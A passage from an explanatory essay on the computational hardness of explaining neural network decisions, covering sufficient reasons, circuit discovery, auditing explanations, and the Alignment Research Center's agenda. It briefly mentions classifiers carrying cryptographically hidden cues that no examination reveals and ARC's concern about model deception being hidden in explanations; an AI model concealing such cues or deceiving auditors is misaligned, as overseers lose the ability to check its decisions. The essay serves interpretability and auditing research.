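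The looser requirement allows shorter explanations, but they are no easier to find. Deciding whether some set of *k* features meets it is NP^PP-complete. PP contains problems of deciding whether more than half of all possibilities pass a test. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) defines NP^PP as the class of problems an NP search could solve if it had an instant solver for PP problems. The NP part comes from searching through the feature sets, and the PP part comes from calculating a probability for each set.

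In practice, sampling handles most of the PP part. A thousand random completions are enough to distinguish a set that preserves the decision 95% of the time from one that does so 90% of the time. Searching through the sets is still hard. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of *d*^(1−*α*) of the smallest, where *d* is the number of features and *α* is any positive number. Listing every feature already gives a set at most *d* times as large as the smallest, so the best guarantee an efficient algorithm could offer is hardly better.

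Exact Shapley values are #P-hard to compute in general, but they are averages, and efficient algorithms approximate them well in some cases. So attributions can be easier to approximate than sufficient reasons, although even exact scores may prove little about a model's behaviour.

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) offer a more useful compromise. In their invented loan example, a strict reason for an approval needs six conditions, but two of them, on income and debt ratio, give the same decision for 98% of the applicants who meet both. Their explanations are weighted sums of at most *k* features that exactly reproduce the model's output for the applicant. The ideal explanation has the lowest relevance error, which measures how far the model's output varies among inputs to which the explanation gives the same score. Finding it is NP^PP-hard for neural networks. They instead minimise the fidelity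 error, a scaled average of the squared difference between the weighted sum and the model's output, and prove that

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−*σ*))*ᵏ* × fidelity error

*σ* controls how closely the test inputs cluster around the original. With five features, the factor is 32 when *σ* is 0 and about 1.3 when *σ* is 3. In experiments, an exact solver found the best weighted sum for the sampled inputs within seconds on small and medium problems. In the same experiments, the method consistently had a lower relevance error than LIME.

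The guarantee is useful only if a short weighted sum fits the model well. For the equal-inputs function with uniform inputs, the lowest fidelity error is 0.375 and the factor is 4, so the bound is 1.5. This bound is uninformative because the error can never exceed 1.

### One decision or all of them

One might expect a whole classifier to be harder to explain than a single decision. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, show that the opposite can be true. An obvious way to find a reason is to start with all the features and drop them one at a time, as long as the decision stays probable enough. Suppose A and B are each 1 in 10% of cases, independently, and the classifier again tests whether they are equal. The input is (1,1) and *δ* is 0.8:

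| Features held fixed | Chance that this decision stays the same | Average chance over all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| A only | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| B only | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

For this decision, dropping either feature lowers the chance to 0.10, so the procedure stops and reports both, even though holding nothing fixed would have met the requirement. But the average over all inputs never falls when one more feature is held fixed, so a procedure that uses the average can't stop while some of the features it reports could still be dropped.

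Bassan and colleagues prove that the average behaves like this for every classifier. An efficient algorithm can therefore find a global reason with no superfluous features on a fixed dataset, even for a neural network. The same task is NP-hard for single decisions. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a local reason whose length is within any bounded factor of the shortest, even when the dataset contains just one record.

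Global reasons are easier to find partly because they guarantee less. For example, a global reason with *δ* = 0.95 could omit a sentence about religion that changes 4% of decisions.

Restricting the model also makes the problem easier. A neural additive model passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the results. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) shows how to find the smallest sufficient reason for such a model by solving a modest number of NP problems, without the nested search that general networks require. But an additive score leaves out interactions between features, like the one in the equal-inputs function.

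### Circuits

Finding and checking an explanation is hard even with full access to a network's weights. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked how hard it is to find a circuit of limited size that reproduces the network's output on its own. For one input, the problem is NP-complete, and a single run is enough to check a proposed circuit. For all possible inputs, it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. They suggest that the gap between these two cases partly explains why some circuits look faithful on test data but fail elsewhere.

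The problem remains intractable for shallow networks and under five common kinds of approximation. Finding the smallest set of neurons to patch is similarly hard. Adolfi and colleagues also strengthened the earlier results on sufficient reasons, which are NP-hard to find even in networks with one hidden layer.

A tractable alternative is to find a circuit that works and one neuron in it whose removal breaks it. One way to do this is to delete neurons from the network in a fixed order. The whole network gives the right output, so if the empty one does not, the output must go wrong at some step. A binary search can find such a step in about 20 runs for a network of a million neurons. The neurons left just before that step form the circuit, and the next one deleted is the neuron that breaks it. However, the circuit may still contain many neurons it does not need.

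Adolfi and colleagues think a well-known automated method, which removes components one at a time when doing so has little effect, often finds circuits of this kind. That would explain why the circuits it finds can be interesting without being minimal, and why they vary so much between tasks.

### Checking explanations from outside

Applicants usually have no access to the model, but they could pool their applications, decisions and explanations and look for contradictions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculated how much data this would take. In their framework, each explanation is a region around the applicant and a simple rule that should match the model's decisions there. From the pooled data, an auditor tries to estimate how many of the rules are wrong too often within their regions.

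The number of cases an auditor needs to check the explanations is roughly proportional to 1/*λ*, where *λ* is the probability that a random applicant falls into the smallest region. Suppose every region covers one applicant in a million and the auditor has 10,000 letters. Each applicant then shares a region with an average of 0.01 others, so the auditor has no other decision to compare with about 99% of the explanations, and the lender could have made those up without the auditor being able to tell.

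Explanations may need regions this small when there are many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give the example of data on three nested spheres, where the inner and outer spheres have one label and the middle sphere has the other. For any ball around a point on the outer sphere, either every linear rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball covers at most 3^(1−*d*) of all the data, where *d* is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion. The example is artificial. They accept that anchors for tables with few features can be auditable, but they expect explanations of images to have extremely small regions.

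Their theorem applies to an auditor who receives randomly drawn cases. An auditor who can query the model could generate a thousand inputs inside a single region and test the rule directly, so they recommend giving auditors more access. But under cryptographic assumptions, a classifier can respond to a cue that no efficient examination reveals, even with full access to the model.

### What a model can work out about itself

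These results also limit self-explanation. Suppose an efficient method could convert any network into one that makes the same decisions and also states the smallest sufficient reason for each within a limited time. Anyone could then solve a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem by converting a network and reading its answer, which would imply P = NP. If P ≠ NP, as is usually conjectured, no such method exists. This holds even if the model is honest and can read all its own weights, because it would still have to do the search. Longer reasoning gives the model more steps, but if each extra feature doubles the work, the search soon exceeds any limit on steps.

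Complexity classes describe how work grows across an unlimited family of problems, so they cannot show that a particular loan model cannot explain a particular refusal. A model can output the whole input as a valid but useless sufficient reason. The complexity limit also doesn't justify leaving religion out of an explanation when religion reversed the decision, since discovering that effect doesn't require a minimal reason.

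### Worst cases and trained networks

The networks in the proofs encode logic puzzles, which practical classifiers such as loan models are not trained to do. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis focuses on the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have an internal structure that makes good circuits easy to find, but argue that the evidence so far is against it. That evidence is largely that existing methods find unfaithful or inconsistent circuits, which could be because the problem is hard in practice or because the methods are poor.

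Finding explanations may still be feasible in some cases. Programs often solve NP-complete logic problems reasonably well in practice, and Adolfi and colleagues propose translating the search for local circuits into such a problem. Koriche and colleagues' solver already handles medium-sized problems. They also describe a result by Blanc and colleagues for randomly drawn inputs rather than the worst case. If a shallow decision tree agrees with the classifier on most inputs, an input's path through the tree usually provides a short set of features that determines the decision with high probability. Whether a large language model has such a tree over features people can name is an empirical question.

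### Searching for explanations during training

The hardness results assume that the search begins with a finished network. Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center, argues in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* that the search could take place alongside training. He starts from the idea that with a formal definition of an explanation and an automatic way to check one, finding explanations becomes a search with a measurable goal, much like training. If the explanation of a behaviour needs no more numbers than the model itself (175 billion for GPT-3), a blind search would take no longer to find the explanation than to find the model. Real training improves a model in small steps, so the argument also depends on each small change in the model requiring only a similarly small change in the explanation.

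Computers, not people, would read an explanation of that size and use it to distinguish different causes of the same output. Christiano's example is a model that predicts a smiling face on camera, either because a person is there or because someone has tampered with the camera. Similarly, a classifier could refuse the same applicant because of debt or because of religion.

Christiano raises a difficulty with the assumption about size. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a rule that takes perhaps 200 bits to write down, but explaining a regularity in the results might require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells. He answers that such a pattern can cause a noticeable regularity only if it often arises by chance, so a search that uses as much computation as running the simulation should find it too. The conjecture then becomes that finding an explanation takes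 no more computation than finding and running the model. Christiano calls this plausible and knows of no clear counterexample, but has no strong argument that it always holds.

A network that encodes a logic puzzle is easy to write down and may be very hard to explain. It is not a decisive counterexample, because ARC wants explanations that yield good estimates of behaviour, and these can fall short of proof. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* discusses the further problem that an explanation has to take some learned facts as given without deriving them, such as that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". The hope is that deception by the model would not be treated as a given in the same way. The same worry applies to a loan model, because an explanation that took "this religion, therefore refuse" as given would hide what the auditor wants to know.

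The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since adopted a more concrete goal. According to its *Competing with sampling*, it began trying in 2025 to predict networks' outputs better than random sampling does. *Low probability estimation* describes the underlying conjecture that whatever random sampling can estimate, an algorithm that uses the network's structure should be able to estimate at least as well. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports success for networks with random weights, using a method that estimates the average output without running the network. For wide networks, this method is more accurate than sampling.

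However, a network with random weights has learned nothing, and an average over random inputs does not explain any single decision. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is still working on extending the method to trained networks, and *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists handling real-world data among the ingredients needed. If the method did extend to trained networks and real-world data, its main advantage for auditors would be with cues too rare to appear in a sample.

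Christiano wrote *Returning to ARC* after he came back as executive director in 2026. He thinks it very likely that trained networks have good explanations in principle, but he puts the chance that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it at "less than 50-50". He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant probability that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.
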